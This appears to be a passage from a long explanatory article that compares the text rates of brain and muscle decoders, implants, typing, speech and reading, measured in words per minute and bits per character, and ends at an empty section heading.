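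A large language model, Qwen3, turns the decoded characters into a sentence, using a numerical representation of each word that is also derived from the brain signal. This reduced the word error rate from 55% to 39%, but raised the character error rate from 28% to 31%. When the signal is poor, the model tends to write a fluent sentence that has little to do with the original, and readers are less likely to notice this kind of error than garbled letters. For one participant, "cars are not allowed on this road" became "had she not fallen down the stairs".

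Only part of the improvement comes from guessing plausible English. *Myovox* (2026), a paper on decoding speech from facial muscles, notes that the language model added about six percentage points when it had only the decoded characters. The other ten or so came from the word representations, and therefore from the brain recordings.

*Text Without Typing* reports that, before a language model was applied, the character error rate fell from roughly 50% with 20 hours of recordings to roughly 25% with 90 hours. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data. That trend cannot continue for long, because another 4.5-fold increase, to about 400 hours, would bring the errors to zero. Still, accuracy had not levelled off by 90 hours, so MEG decoders will probably improve further with more data.

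The second version used only MEG, so these results don't show how much EEG would improve with more data. Half of the MEG sensors gave nearly the same accuracy as all of them, so MEG's advantage may come more from signal quality than from the number of sensors.

### Heard speech and inner speech

Speech would be a better target than typing for people who cannot move their hands. Most research using recordings from outside the skull has studied speech that people listen to, because researchers know exactly which word they heard and when. *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026) cites an experiment in which software tried to match brain recordings to the audio people had heard. The right audio was among the software's top ten guesses up to 71% of the time with MEG, but only 26% with EEG.

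Single words remain difficult to identify even with MEG. Mantegna and colleagues organised a competition to identify which of 50 words a person was hearing. For one volunteer with about 80 hours of recordings, their reference decoder picked the right word 26% of the time, against 2% by chance. After accounting for words outside the list of 50, this came to 0.22 bits per word heard. For people with less than an hour of recordings each, accuracy was 6%. The listeners were not trying to send anything, so these figures are closer to device capacity than to user throughput.

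Inner speech is even harder to read. The person makes no movement or sound, so the researcher does not know exactly when they "say" a word and cannot label the training data precisely. Inner speech also largely lacks the brain signals that accompany real movements and hearing one's own voice.

In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, Csaky (2023) tried to make up for this by recording a few participants over many trials and sessions of inner speech, using both EEG and MEG. The thesis describes the decoding results as "mostly negative". They are not conclusive, because there were few participants and decoders have improved since. But they are informative, because poor results are usually blamed on too few repetitions, and this study was designed to provide many. Implants have had more success with inner speech.

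Some researchers aim for the meaning of a sentence instead of its words. Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) reason in *The Semantic Bottleneck* that meaning involves many areas of the cortex and changes more slowly than speech sounds, so more of it should survive the blurring. Their system estimates the meaning of a whole heard sentence from MEG and then generates text to match. It outperformed earlier methods at the sentence level. The drawback is that software chooses the wording, and Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Neurons to Conversation* that with such targets the language model can outweigh the evidence from the brain.

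### Reading the muscles at the wrist

Muscle signals are easier to record without surgery than brain signals. To move the hand, the brain sends a command down the spinal cord to motor neurons. Each motor neuron makes a group of muscle fibres fire at once, which amplifies the nerve signal. Electrodes on the nearby skin can pick up the amplified signal without the skull in the way or the brain's other activity mixed in.

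Kaifosh and Reardon (2025), in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, used these signals in a wristband developed at Meta. Its 48 electrode pins form 16 recording channels, each sampled 2,000 times a second. Users write by holding their fingers together as if around a pen and tracing the letters. In a live test, 20 people new to the device copied phrases at a median of 20.9 wpm after practice, with about 4 to 5% of characters wrong.

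The decoder needed no calibration for individual users because the researchers had trained it on recordings from more than 6,500 other people. Training it further on 20 minutes of a user's own data reduced the median error by 16% in offline tests.

Kaifosh and Reardon put the wristband's speed at 528 bits a minute, compared with 100 to 300 for EEG spellers. That is about 5 bits per character, so these are not text bits. By this measure, the wristband is only slightly ahead of the flicker record of 473 bits a minute. The gap is wider for actual writing. At 20.9 wpm, the wristband produces 1.7 text bits a second, more than twice the rate of the volunteers who typed "faster than ever" with a flicker speller.

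The wristband has little room to get faster as long as people use it for handwriting. Another group wrote similar phrases with a finger on a surface, without a decoder, and reached only 25.1 wpm. The wristband also needs working nerves and muscles, so it cannot replace a brain interface for someone whose motor neurons no longer reach the hand.

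## How fast people type and speak

Zheng and Meister give 120 wpm as the speed of an advanced typist. This is a demanding benchmark for brain interfaces because it is more than twice the average speed of ordinary computer users.

### Typing

Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, recorded the typing of 168,960 volunteers through a website that offers typing tests. Each volunteer memorised 15 English sentences, one at a time, and typed each as quickly and accurately as possible. The average speed was 51.6 wpm. The slowest tenth averaged 20.9 wpm and the fastest tenth 89.6 wpm, with a few people reaching 120 wpm or more.

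These speeds include the time people spent correcting mistakes. About 6% of key presses were deletions, and about 1% of the characters in the finished text were wrong. But timing started at the first key press, so the speeds leave out the time people spent reading and memorising each sentence. They are also speeds for copying text rather than composing it.

The volunteers probably type faster than the general public. Their average age was 24.5, 72% had taken a typing course, and they had come to the website to test their typing. Older studies of mainly professional typists, working on typewriters, found speeds of only about 60 to 75 wpm, so 120 wpm is exceptional even for a professional.

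Fast typists differ from slow ones mainly in the interval from one key press to the next, which was 122 milliseconds for the fast group and 481 for the slow one. The time they held each key down differed less, at 104 milliseconds on average for fast typists and 129 for slow ones. For half of their keystrokes, fast typists pressed the next key before releasing the last. A flicker speller doesn't allow this overlap, because the eyes can rest on only one key at a time.

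Typing on a phone is about 15 wpm slower. Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, gave the same task to 37,370 volunteers, who averaged 36.2 wpm and left 2.3% of characters wrong. The fastest exceeded 80 wpm. People who typed with both thumbs averaged 38 wpm. Teenagers averaged about 40 wpm, compared with 26 for people in their fifties.

These volunteers, too, had chosen to take a typing test, so the researchers selected 1,475 Americans who matched the US population in age, gender and type of phone. This group averaged 36.0 wpm, almost the same as the full sample. Everyday typing may be a little slower. In an earlier study that Palin and colleagues cite, 30 people averaged 32.1 wpm while using a modified phone keyboard in daily life for three weeks.

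People who relied on autocorrect averaged 43.4 wpm, compared with 34.8 for those who used no software help and 32.8 for those who picked words from a list of predictions. Slow typists may be more likely to use the list. Palin and colleagues also suspect that prediction offers little to fast typists because looking at the list takes time. A P300 speller needs several seconds for each letter, which may explain why word prediction is so much more useful there.

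### Handwriting and pointing

Handwriting is slower than either kind of typing, judging by Kaifosh and Reardon's study, in which people writing with a finger reached 25.1 wpm. Writing with a pen might be somewhat faster or slower, but the hand has to trace the same letters.

Researchers measure pointing speed in bits per second because a mouse produces no text on its own. The usual method is based on the work of the psychologist Paul Fitts, who found in 1954 that the time needed to hit a target depends on its distance D and width W. He defined the difficulty of a movement as log2(2D/W) bits. A target 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of log2 16, or 4 bits, so a person who hits it in 0.4 seconds scores 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister, citing Fitts, list 10 to 12 bits per second for the best performance in laboratory movement tasks.

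These scores measure how precisely the hand can move in a given time. They are not mouse speeds, and the bits are not bits of a message. In Fitts's best-known task, people tapped back and forth between two metal plates with a stylus, so anyone watching could predict where the next tap would land. The achieved bit rate is closer to the amount of information a mouse user sends to the computer each second. A person who clicked on one randomly chosen square in a 6 × 6 grid every second, without mistakes, would achieve log2 35, or 5.1 bits a second.

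### Speech

Most people can talk much faster than they can type. Zheng and Meister use 160 wpm for speech, the recommended speed for narrating an instructional presentation in English. Measured speeds are similar or slightly higher. In *Profiling Speech and Pausing in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS) and Frontotemporal Dementia*, 32 healthy people read a passage aloud at 177 wpm on average, while four groups of patients with ALS averaged between 104 and 157 wpm.

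*No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* compares reading aloud with free speech in the same adults. They read aloud at 160 wpm, and talked about their daily routines at 176 wpm and their experiences of COVID-19 at 180 wpm. Free speech had more words per minute only because it contained many short words. It had fewer syllables per minute, at 247 compared with 283 for reading aloud.

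The participants produced 393 syllables a minute when they counted from one to ten, about 60% more than in free speech. So they could move their mouths faster than they did when they talked, and presumably needed the extra time to decide what to say.

*Preprocessing Large-Scale Conversational Datasets* reports that people in recordings from behavioural health care spoke at an average of 2.9 words a second, or 174 wpm, while they were talking. Over whole sessions, including silences, the combined rate for everyone in the conversation was 130 wpm, so each person contributed less. Short replies are also slower. Yuan, Liberman and Cieri (2006), in *Towards an Integrated Understanding of Speaking Rate in Conversation*, found that speaking rate in telephone calls rises rapidly as a turn grows from one word to seven.

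The same paper on health care recordings cites a range of 1.85 to 4.86 words a second for American conversation, or 111 to 292 wpm. Few people are likely to keep up the top speed for long.

### Where one bit per character comes from

Converting these speeds into text bits requires knowing how much information a character of English carries. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. The true figure is lower, and Shannon estimated it in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by asking people to guess a text letter by letter.

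The guesser knew the text up to a certain point and kept guessing the next letter until they got it right. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the first guess was correct 79 times. If we replace every letter with the number of guesses it took, the new string is mostly ones, but it still contains all the information in the text. This is because an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could use the numbers to recover every letter. The entropy of the text therefore can't be higher than the entropy of the numbers, which is easy to calculate from how often each number occurs.

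When the guesser knew the preceding 100 letters or so, the first guess was right 80% of the time. The entropy of the number of guesses needed per letter was 1.3 bits, which is an upper bound on the entropy of the text. Shannon calculated that the lowest entropy that could have produced the same record of guesses was 0.6 bits per letter. The familiar figure of 1 bit per character is a round number between the two.

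Shannon warned that the sampling error was considerable. He drew his main set of samples from one biography of Thomas Jefferson and ignored punctuation and capital letters. Newspaper articles, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder to guess.

Most later estimates are near the top of Shannon's range or above it. In 1978, Cover and King had people bet on the next letter of the same text and obtained an upper bound of 1.25 bits, according to *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996). *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists 1.46 bits from a method based on data compression and 1.77 from one based on matching strings. These higher figures are consistent with Shannon's, because a predictor that misses some of the patterns in a language makes the language look less predictable than it is.

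Large language models are much better predictors, and they give a probability for every possible next piece of text. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran a model on 925 stories from Reddit and measured 2.56 nats per token. A nat is 1.44 bits, and a token is a word or part of a word, which they assume is three or four characters long. That gives 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, which agrees well with Shannon's estimate.

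There may be no single correct value, however. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four language models on a large collection of web pages. With 100 characters of context, the results were within Shannon's bounds, but the bits per character kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. A brief message has little text before it, so its characters may carry more than 1 bit each, unless the situation makes the message easy to guess.

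This uncertainty affects the rates in the table. An expert typist's 10 bits a second, for example, could be anywhere from 6 to 13 within Shannon's bounds.

| Channel | Words a minute | Text bits a second, at 1 bit per character | Same, at 0.6 to 1.3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop typing, average | 51.6 | 4.3 | 2.6–5.6 |
| Desktop typing, fastest tenth | 89.6 | 7.5 | 4.5–9.7 |
| Desktop typing, expert | 120 | 10 | 6–13 |
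| Phone typing, average | 36.2 | 3.0 | 1.8–3.9 |
| Phone typing, fastest | 80 | 6.7 | 4–8.7 |
| Writing with a finger | 25.1 | 2.1 | 1.3–2.7 |
| Speech, comfortable narration | 160 | 13 | 8–17 |

The uncertainty about bits per character does not change the ranking, because every row uses the same value. It matters only when we compare text speeds with other measures, such as a speller's information transfer rate (ITR).

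The speech figure involves another approximation, because speech researchers count actual words instead of five-character ones. The two are close in English, where the average word has 4.5 letters according to Shannon, or 5.5 characters with the space. Casual speech uses shorter words, so 180 wpm of chat may contain no more text than 160 wpm of narration.

### Why another study puts speech at 39 bits a second

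*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) recorded 170 people reading 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages of Europe and Asia. The speakers had practised the texts, and the researchers cut out all pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. The average speed was 6.63 syllables a second, though some people spoke twice as fast as others.

The researchers then calculated the average information per syllable in each language from large collections of written text. It ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. A summary by the French research organisation CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, explains that 5 bits correspond to a choice among 32 syllables and 8 bits to a choice among 256. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable tend to talk faster, which largely evens out the differences.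 Multiplying information per syllable by syllables per second gave an average of 39 bits a second.

Coupé and colleagues accounted for how common each syllable is and which syllable came before it in the same word, but nothing earlier, so their calculation assumes that at the start of every word the listener has no idea what the sentence is about. Their result therefore does not mean that people talk three times as fast as Zheng and Meister assumed.

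A reader quoted in Language Log's discussion of the study, *Speed vs. efficiency in speech production and reception* (2019), gives a speed of 6.19 syllables a second for English, taken from earlier work by members of the same team. At that speed, 39 bits a second would be 6.3 bits per syllable, as if the listener had to choose among about 80 equally likely syllables each time. But someone who has just heard "I'd like a cup of" can guess that the next syllable is probably "tea" or the start of "coffee".

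Shannon's paper can be used to check that missing context explains most of the gap. He calculated that an English word carries 11.82 bits if one knows only how common each word is, which comes to 32 bits a second at 160 wpm. The same speech carries only 13 bits a second if the listener can also use everything said so far. The remaining difference between 32 and 39 is small enough that cutting out the pauses could account for much of it.

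Both figures are therefore legitimate measurements of ordinary talking. The higher one suits Coupé and colleagues' purpose of comparing languages by their sounds, but it is misleading when compared with bits counted from text. Zheng and Meister's table lists 39 bits a second for speech and 10 for typing, which makes talking look four times as fast as expert typing. In words per minute, talking is only a third faster.

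### Reading and listening

People take in language faster than they produce it. The adults who read aloud at 160 wpm read silently at 252 wpm, or 21 text bits a second. Zheng and Meister give a higher range for reading, 28 to 45 bits a second, or about 340 to 540 wpm at 1 bit per character. Their figure for listening, 13 bits a second, is based on a comfortable narration speed of 160 wpm, so it is not a maximum. *Talk like me*, a study of voice interfaces for elderly people, puts the limit of acceptable speech at about 300 wpm (25 text bits a second), beyond which listeners may have trouble following.

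Zheng and Meister argue that perception and movement run at closely matched rates. For language, the match is only rough and depends on whether people speak or type. Silent reading was only about 40% faster than free speech in the same people, but it was nearly five times as fast as the average for typing on a computer in the typing studies and seven times as fast as the average for typing on a phone. People who find that a computer responds faster than they can type could therefore remove most of the imbalance by talking to it.

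## Implants that decode hand movements

Researchers in BrainGate, an American clinical trial of intracortical implants, have decoded text from paralysed people's attempts to move their hands. Participants have steered a cursor over an on-screen keyboard, tried to write with an imaginary pen and tried to type with all ten fingers. Between 2017 and 2026 the best speed from attempted hand movements rose from about 40 characters a minute to 110.

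### Steering a cursor

A neuron in the hand area fires faster when the person wants to move in some directions than in others. If a neuron fires 20 times a second at rest and 30 times when the person wants to go right, it averages 1 spike or 1.5 spikes in a twentieth of a second. Chance variation easily hides that difference, so the decoder has to combine many neurons.

Pandarinath and colleagues did this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements. During calibration, the software learned how the firing on each electrode depended on the direction and speed the participant intended. It then repeated one calculation many times a second:

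new velocity = predicted velocity + K × (observed firing − expected firing)

The prediction is based on the previous velocity, since hands rarely change direction instantly. The expected firing is what the electrodes would record if the prediction were right. K sets how strongly the cursor reacts when the recorded firing differs from the expected firing, and it should be small when the signals are noisy. Two of the three participants clicked by trying to squeeze their other hand, which a separate algorithm detected. The third held the cursor still on the target instead.

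The fastest of the three participants was the man with a spinal cord injury, identified by the BrainGate code T5. He averaged 3.7 bits a second on the grid and 39 characters a minute in text. A woman with ALS reached 2.2 bits a second and 32 characters a minute, and a man with ALS reached 1.4 bits a second and 13.5 characters a minute. The previous best for an implant without word completion was 9.4 characters a minute. Pandarinath and colleagues designed the tests to measure peak performance, with two-minute blocks and frequent recalibration. They cite a survey in which 59% of people with ALS said they would be satisfied with 10 to 14 characters a minute, so even the slowest result could be useful.

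Part of the speed came from the keyboard layout. The woman with ALS typed 1.3 times as fast on one that shortened the cursor's path as on QWERTY.

The size of the grid also affects the score. When T5 switched from 36 squares to 81, his bit rate rose from 3.7 to 4.2 because each selection was worth 6.3 bits instead of 5.1. His net correct selections fell only slightly, from about 0.72 a second to 0.66.

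### Neuralink's Webgrid scores

Neuralink measures its implant with a similar grid task called Webgrid. Its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, scored 4.6 bits a second in his first research session and later reached 8.0, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024). In between, his daily best fell to about 2 because many of the implant's thin electrode threads had slipped out of his brain. Arbaugh says in Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip* that 85% of the threads had moved out of position. His scores recovered after Neuralink's engineers made the recording software more sensitive and improved the decoder. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives his later record as 9.5 bits a second.

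Others have since been faster. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which summarises a company announcement from January 2026, reports that Neuralink had 21 participants and that several had exceeded the 8 to 10 bits a second typical of people using a mouse. One passed 10 in his first week. In October 2026, Neuralink's *Updates* announced a record of 11.32 bits a second. The company had first trained the decoder on 50,000 hours of brain recordings that weren't labelled with what the person was trying to do. It says this also kept decoders working for weeks without recalibration, which may matter more to users than the extra speed.

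Neuralink measured all these scores itself, and the figure for mouse users is also its own. The implant scores are mostly personal records or daily peaks, whereas T5's 3.7 was an average. ElonX gives 17.1 bits a second as the best score at Neuralink, presumably set with a mouse, so a very good mouse user is still well ahead of the implants.

Webgrid scores are also a poor measure of typing speed. The public version has 30 × 30 squares, which makes each correct selection worth 9.8 bits by the usual formula. If Arbaugh set his record of 9.5 bits a second on a grid of that size, he made just under one net selection a second. That is only about a third more than T5 managed, although Arbaugh's squares were far smaller and so harder to hit. At the same pace on a keyboard, he would type about 58 characters a minute, or one text bit a second. Larger keys would probably let him go somewhat faster,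 but he would still be far slower than an expert typist, who produces 10 text bits a second.

A cursor has advantages that typing speed doesn't measure. Arbaugh uses his to play chess and browse the internet, and the man in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* used one as a mouse alongside his speech decoder.

### Writing with an imaginary pen

Engineers can speed up a cursor decoder by making the cursor more responsive, but at some point decoding errors make it uncontrollable. Willett, Avansino and colleagues (2021), in *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting*, avoided this limit by decoding attempted handwriting instead. They asked T5, who had been fastest with the cursor, to imagine holding a pen and try to write on ruled paper, though his hand could only twitch. He tried to print each letter on top of the last, with a ">" for a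 space and a "~" for a full stop because these were easier to detect.

The software counted the spikes on each of T5's 192 electrodes in 20-millisecond steps, smoothed the counts and passed them to a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier steps. The network estimated the probability of each of the 31 characters and the probability that T5 had started a new one. When the second estimate crossed a threshold, the software waited 0.3 seconds and displayed the most likely character. The network's output was delayed by one second so that it could process the whole letter. Characters appeared roughly half a second after T5 had finished them.

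The network was hard to train because nobody could see when T5 was writing each letter. The researchers first had him write single letters and averaged the recordings of each letter into a template. They then used the templates to find where each letter began in recordings of whole sentences. Even by the last day they had only 572 training sentences, so they cut the recordings into single letters and reassembled these into artificial sentences.

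In the live tests, T5 copied sentences that the network had not been trained on. His speed levelled off at 90 characters a minute, and an average of 94.1% of characters were correct over five days. If he had corrected his errors with a backspace key, which the system lacked, he would have produced about 80 characters of corrected text a minute. When he answered questions in his own words, he wrote 73.8 characters a minute, and 8.5% of them were wrong.

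T5 took part in both studies, so differences between people cannot explain why he wrote more than twice as fast as he had typed with the cursor. The decoding software had also changed, though, so the switch to handwriting may not account for the whole gain. He is also not a typical user, since he had the best results of the three people in the cursor study.

### Why letters are easier to tell apart than straight lines

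Willett and colleagues suggest that handwriting works well because writing letters produces more varied patterns of brain activity over time than moving in straight lines does. A decoder mostly confuses movements that produce similar activity, so its accuracy depends more on how much the most similar patterns differ than on the average difference between patterns.

A simplified example shows how changes in activity over time can help. Suppose the neurons' activity can only rise and fall together, so that a single number between −1 and 1 describes it at any moment. If activity stays constant during each of four movements, the best-separated values are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, with neighbours 2/3 apart. If it can change halfway through, the movements can instead use the patterns (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), any two of which differ by 2 in at least one half. The distance between nearest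 neighbours, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences over both halves, grows from 0.94 to 2. The decoder can therefore tolerate about twice as much noise with no additional neurons.

The researchers tested the idea by comparing T5's attempts at 16 straight pen strokes with 16 letters. The nearest neighbours among the neural patterns were 72% further apart for letters, although the average distance between patterns was no larger. The patterns for letters were only 1.24 times as varied across electrodes, but 2.65 times as varied over time.

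This is good evidence that a single letter is easier to identify than a single stroke, but it explains only part of the difference in speed. The strokes took 0.6 seconds and the letters one second, but the researchers stretched the recordings to the same length before comparing them. In actual use, shorter movements leave time for more selections. People steering a cursor can also see where it is going and correct it, while someone making a single stroke cannot. Willett and colleagues describe temporal variety as one of possibly several factors.

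If they are right, the Latin alphabet is not the best choice for a decoder, because most of its letters begin with a downstroke or an anticlockwise curl. The researchers designed an alphabet with more distinct shapes, and it was easier to decode in simulations. However, users would have to learn it, whereas T5 already knew how to write the Latin alphabet.

### Typing with ten fingers

Typing is another skill that many people already have. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, March 2026) presents a decoder for attempted finger movements. The user sees a QWERTY keyboard on which each key corresponds to one finger and one of three movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* describes these movements as up, down or curled. Ten fingers with three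 movements each give 30 possible keys. A recurrent network estimates the probability of each key every 20 milliseconds, and a language model turns these estimates into a sentence. Calibrating the system took as few as 30 sentences.

T18, a man with a spinal cord injury in the neck, reached 110 characters (22 words) a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. The other participant, T17, has ALS and reached 47 characters a minute. Nature Asia's *Neuroscience* (2026) puts T18's speed at 81% of that of able-bodied people on a smartphone. The comparison is presumably with people his age, because 22 words a minute is about 61% of the 36 that Palin and colleagues measured for phone users in general.

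Both typing speeds are peak speeds. Hashimoto, Jude and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, followed T18 through seven sessions over about two months and found that his average speed rose from 34 to 91 characters a minute. That final average is about the same as T5's 90 characters a minute with the imaginary pen. The two men also had different numbers of electrodes, so the record of 110 does not show that typing is inherently faster than handwriting.

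Movements can differ in which finger makes them as well as in how they unfold over time, so short, simple finger movements can produce the distinct brain activity a decoder needs, as varied pen strokes do. Before T18 started typing, he attempted the 30 movements one by one, and a neural network distinguished them from one another and from rest with 94% accuracy.

As T18 typed faster, the neural patterns for different keys became more similar, and a simple classifier trained separately on each session became less accurate. The live decoder stayed about as accurate, perhaps because it had more training data by then. Practised typing may therefore produce text faster even if individual keystrokes are harder to decode.

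Several things could explain why T17 was so much slower. The data set published with *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing* shows that both participants had six arrays of 64 electrodes, but in different places. T18's arrays were all in the upper part of the motor strip, which includes the hand area, with four on the left side of the brain and two on the right. T17's were all on the left, and only two were in that upper part. T17 also had far less practice. The data set lists 1,160 sentences that T18 copied with the decoder running and only 60 for T17, who typed another 104 freely. ALS may also have contributed, and two participants are too few to separate these causes.

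Neuralink has reported that its participants typed at up to 40 wpm by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla North. That is nearly twice T18's record and slightly faster than the average phone user. Tesla North gives no error rate and does not mention whether the participants were copying text or whether software completed their words. Until Neuralink publishes these details, 22 wpm remains the best documented speed for decoding hand movements.

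### What the language model contributes

Hashimoto and colleagues found that the typing network on its own got about 10% of characters wrong. If such errors were spread at random, they would put an error in about four in ten five-letter words, yet only 1.6% of words were wrong in the final text at T18's top speed.

The language model corrects decoding errors by combining the brain signal with what is likely in English. Suppose the user has typed "th" and the network gives "d" three times the probability of "e". If "e" is a hundred times as common as "d" in that position in English text, the combined odds favour "e" by about 33 to 1. The typing system uses a 5-gram model, which predicts each item from the four before it. The system can also revise earlier guesses as the sentence continues.

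Willett and colleagues measured how a language model affected errors in decoded handwriting. Without one, 5.9% of T5's characters and 25% of his words were wrong. When the researchers later applied a language model to the recorded output, these error rates fell to 0.9% and 3.4%. The model had a 50,000-word vocabulary and replaced some words that weren't in it, changing "epidural" to "epidermal" and "sailfish" to "salt fish". A language model is of little use for passwords and can wrongly replace unusual names.

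Users still have to attempt every letter in both systems because the model does not complete words. The model increases speed indirectly by correcting errors, which lets users type faster than the network can reliably decode.

### Why more electrodes may help

If every electrode carried equal information and independent noise, the distance between two patterns, relative to the noise, would grow with the square root of the number of electrodes. Going from T5's 192 electrodes to T18's 384 would increase it by 41%. The real gain is probably smaller, because neighbouring electrodes share some noise and not all electrodes pick up clear signals. About three years after T5's operation, only 92 of his 192 electrodes passed a conservative test for spiking activity.

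Electrodes in additional places can provide different information. Hashimoto and colleagues found that the arrays on the right side of T18's brain mainly distinguished one hand from the other, while those on the left carried more information about the finger and the type of movement. Their classifier was most accurate with all six arrays. This suggests that T17 was at a disadvantage, having no arrays on the right and a decoder that apparently used only 256 electrodes.

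Spare electrodes also protect against failures. Arbaugh's score dropped sharply when the threads moved, but better software then let him beat his earlier record with only about 15% of the electrodes active, according to ElonX. Electrode count therefore predicts speed poorly when the decoders differ.

T18's speed nearly tripled while the number of electrodes and the design of the decoder stayed the same and the decoder's accuracy hardly changed, so at first his skill at the new task limited him more than the hardware did. His speed had levelled off by the last sessions. In Brown University's announcement, Jude suggests that a personalised keyboard or a form of stenography, in which each stroke stands for more than one letter, could make typing faster.

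## Implants that decode attempted speech

Most people talk at about 160 wpm, seven times as fast as the best documented typing implant. Decoding speech could therefore be much faster than decoding hand movements. To decode speech, surgeons place electrodes on or in the part of the motor cortex that controls the lips, jaw, tongue and larynx. When someone with ALS or a stroke tries to talk, neurons there still fire in patterns that depend on the intended sounds, even if the speech is unintelligible.

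### From brain activity to words

Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, has used a speech implant for longer than anyone else on record. He is the participant in both *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) and *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (June 2026), by Nicholas Card and colleagues. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the speech area on the left side of his brain. Every 20 milliseconds, software counts the voltage spikes at each electrode and measures the signal's power in the frequency range where spikes occur, which gives the decoder 512 numbers each time.

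A neural network converts the recorded brain signals into probabilities for phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another. The system uses 39 phonemes for American English. Every 80 milliseconds, the network assigns a probability to each phoneme, to silence and to a "blank", which adds no sound to the output.

The blank helps because, as with handwriting, nobody knows exactly when the user attempts each sound. During training, the network only has to produce the right phonemes in the right order. Immediate repeats count once and blanks drop out, so "k, k, blank, a, t" and "k, a, a, blank, t" are both correct outputs for "cat". Training raises the combined probability of all the correct outputs, without anyone having to mark where each sound began.

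Phonemes also let the system produce words the user never practised, because new words consist of the same 39 sounds. But phonemes alone don't determine the text, because "their" and "there" sound identical and the network often can't clearly distinguish similar sounds. A language model therefore searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for sequences that fit both the phoneme probabilities and ordinary English.

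The words appear on a screen while Harrell is still speaking. When he stops, the system processes the whole sentence again. According to the *Peer Review File* published with the 2026 paper, a larger word model lists the 100 most likely sentences, and a large language model then ranks them. Since the second year, the language model has also used his recent sentences to rank them. Harrell can correct the result, paste it into another program or have it read aloud in a synthetic voice that resembles his own before the disease.

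### Delays and errors

While Harrell is speaking, each word appears about 0.2 seconds late. Most of this delay comes from a smoothing step that averages each moment of the signal with the moments just after it, so the software has to wait for them. The final version of each sentence takes longer. With the newest network, it appeared a median of 1.8 seconds after he stopped speaking, and the language models took up nearly all of that time. The median was 1.2 seconds for sentences of fewer than 20 words and 5.2 seconds for longer ones.

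A speed in words per minute may not reflect such waits. At 56 wpm, a 25-word sentence takes 27 seconds, and a further wait of 5.2 seconds would lower the effective speed to 47 wpm. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* argues that some decoders achieve impressive scores by recording long blocks of data and then looking back over them, which is too slow for conversation. The objection is sound, although Paradromics makes a competing implant.

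The brain signal changes from day to day and with alertness, which can cause errors. When Harrell fell asleep with the decoder running, it occasionally detected speech and produced nonsense sentences. The software continually retrains the network on new recordings to keep up with slower changes. A bug in this retraining reduced accuracy until the team fixed it 412 days after the operation.

As in Meta's typing decoder, the language model can also turn errors into real words, which makes them harder to spot. One failed sentence included the phrase "i want to get access to the premium waters for the anna doll". Very short sentences are difficult because they give the model little context. Harrell reports that the decoder works much better on longer sentences than on those of three words or fewer. However, each additional word is another chance for a mistake.

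### Fast but inaccurate, then accurate but slow

Two studies from 2023 showed that speech implants could be several times faster than cursors or handwriting. At Stanford, researchers decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS at 62 wpm, according to Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*. The system could choose among 125,000 words. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a woman with severe paralysis reached 78 wpm, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu. Her electrodes lay on the surface of the brain, and the decoder also drove an on-screen avatar with a synthetic voice.

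Both systems got about one word in four wrong, so most sentences of ordinary length contained an error. The word error rate was 23.8% at Stanford and about 25% at UCSF, where the decoder had the much easier task of choosing among roughly 1,000 words.

The 2024 study of Harrell reduced the error rate to 2.5%, again with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and kept it there for more than eight months after the operation. Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man* quotes Christian Herff, a neuroscientist who was not involved: "We can basically call it perfect." But *A Lost Voice Regained* notes that Harrell averaged only 31.6 wpm, about half the speed at Stanford. His later results suggest that his way of speaking limited his speed more than the decoder did.

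### Silent speech

At first Harrell tried to speak aloud, which takes a lot of effort with ALS. The researchers told him to use whatever felt natural and sustainable, and over time he switched to moving his face without making a sound. His speed rose from about 30 wpm to more than 50.

Card and colleagues compared the two methods by having him copy sentences from a screen. He averaged 30.6 wpm with more than 99% of words correct when speaking aloud, and 49.7 wpm with 96.5% correct when speaking silently. If each wrong word takes up the time of two extra words, silent speech still gives about 46 wpm, compared with 30 for speaking aloud.

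In the 2026 paper, Harrell reached 99% accuracy while copying sentences aloud, at little more than half the 56 wpm that the paper also reports.

Card and colleagues suspect that speaking aloud is easier to decode because Harrell attempts the movements more strongly and precisely, which would make the brain signals stand out more from the noise. Their recordings only partly support this. One of the four arrays responded more strongly to speaking aloud and another to speaking silently, while the other two gave mixed results.

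### Nearly two years at home

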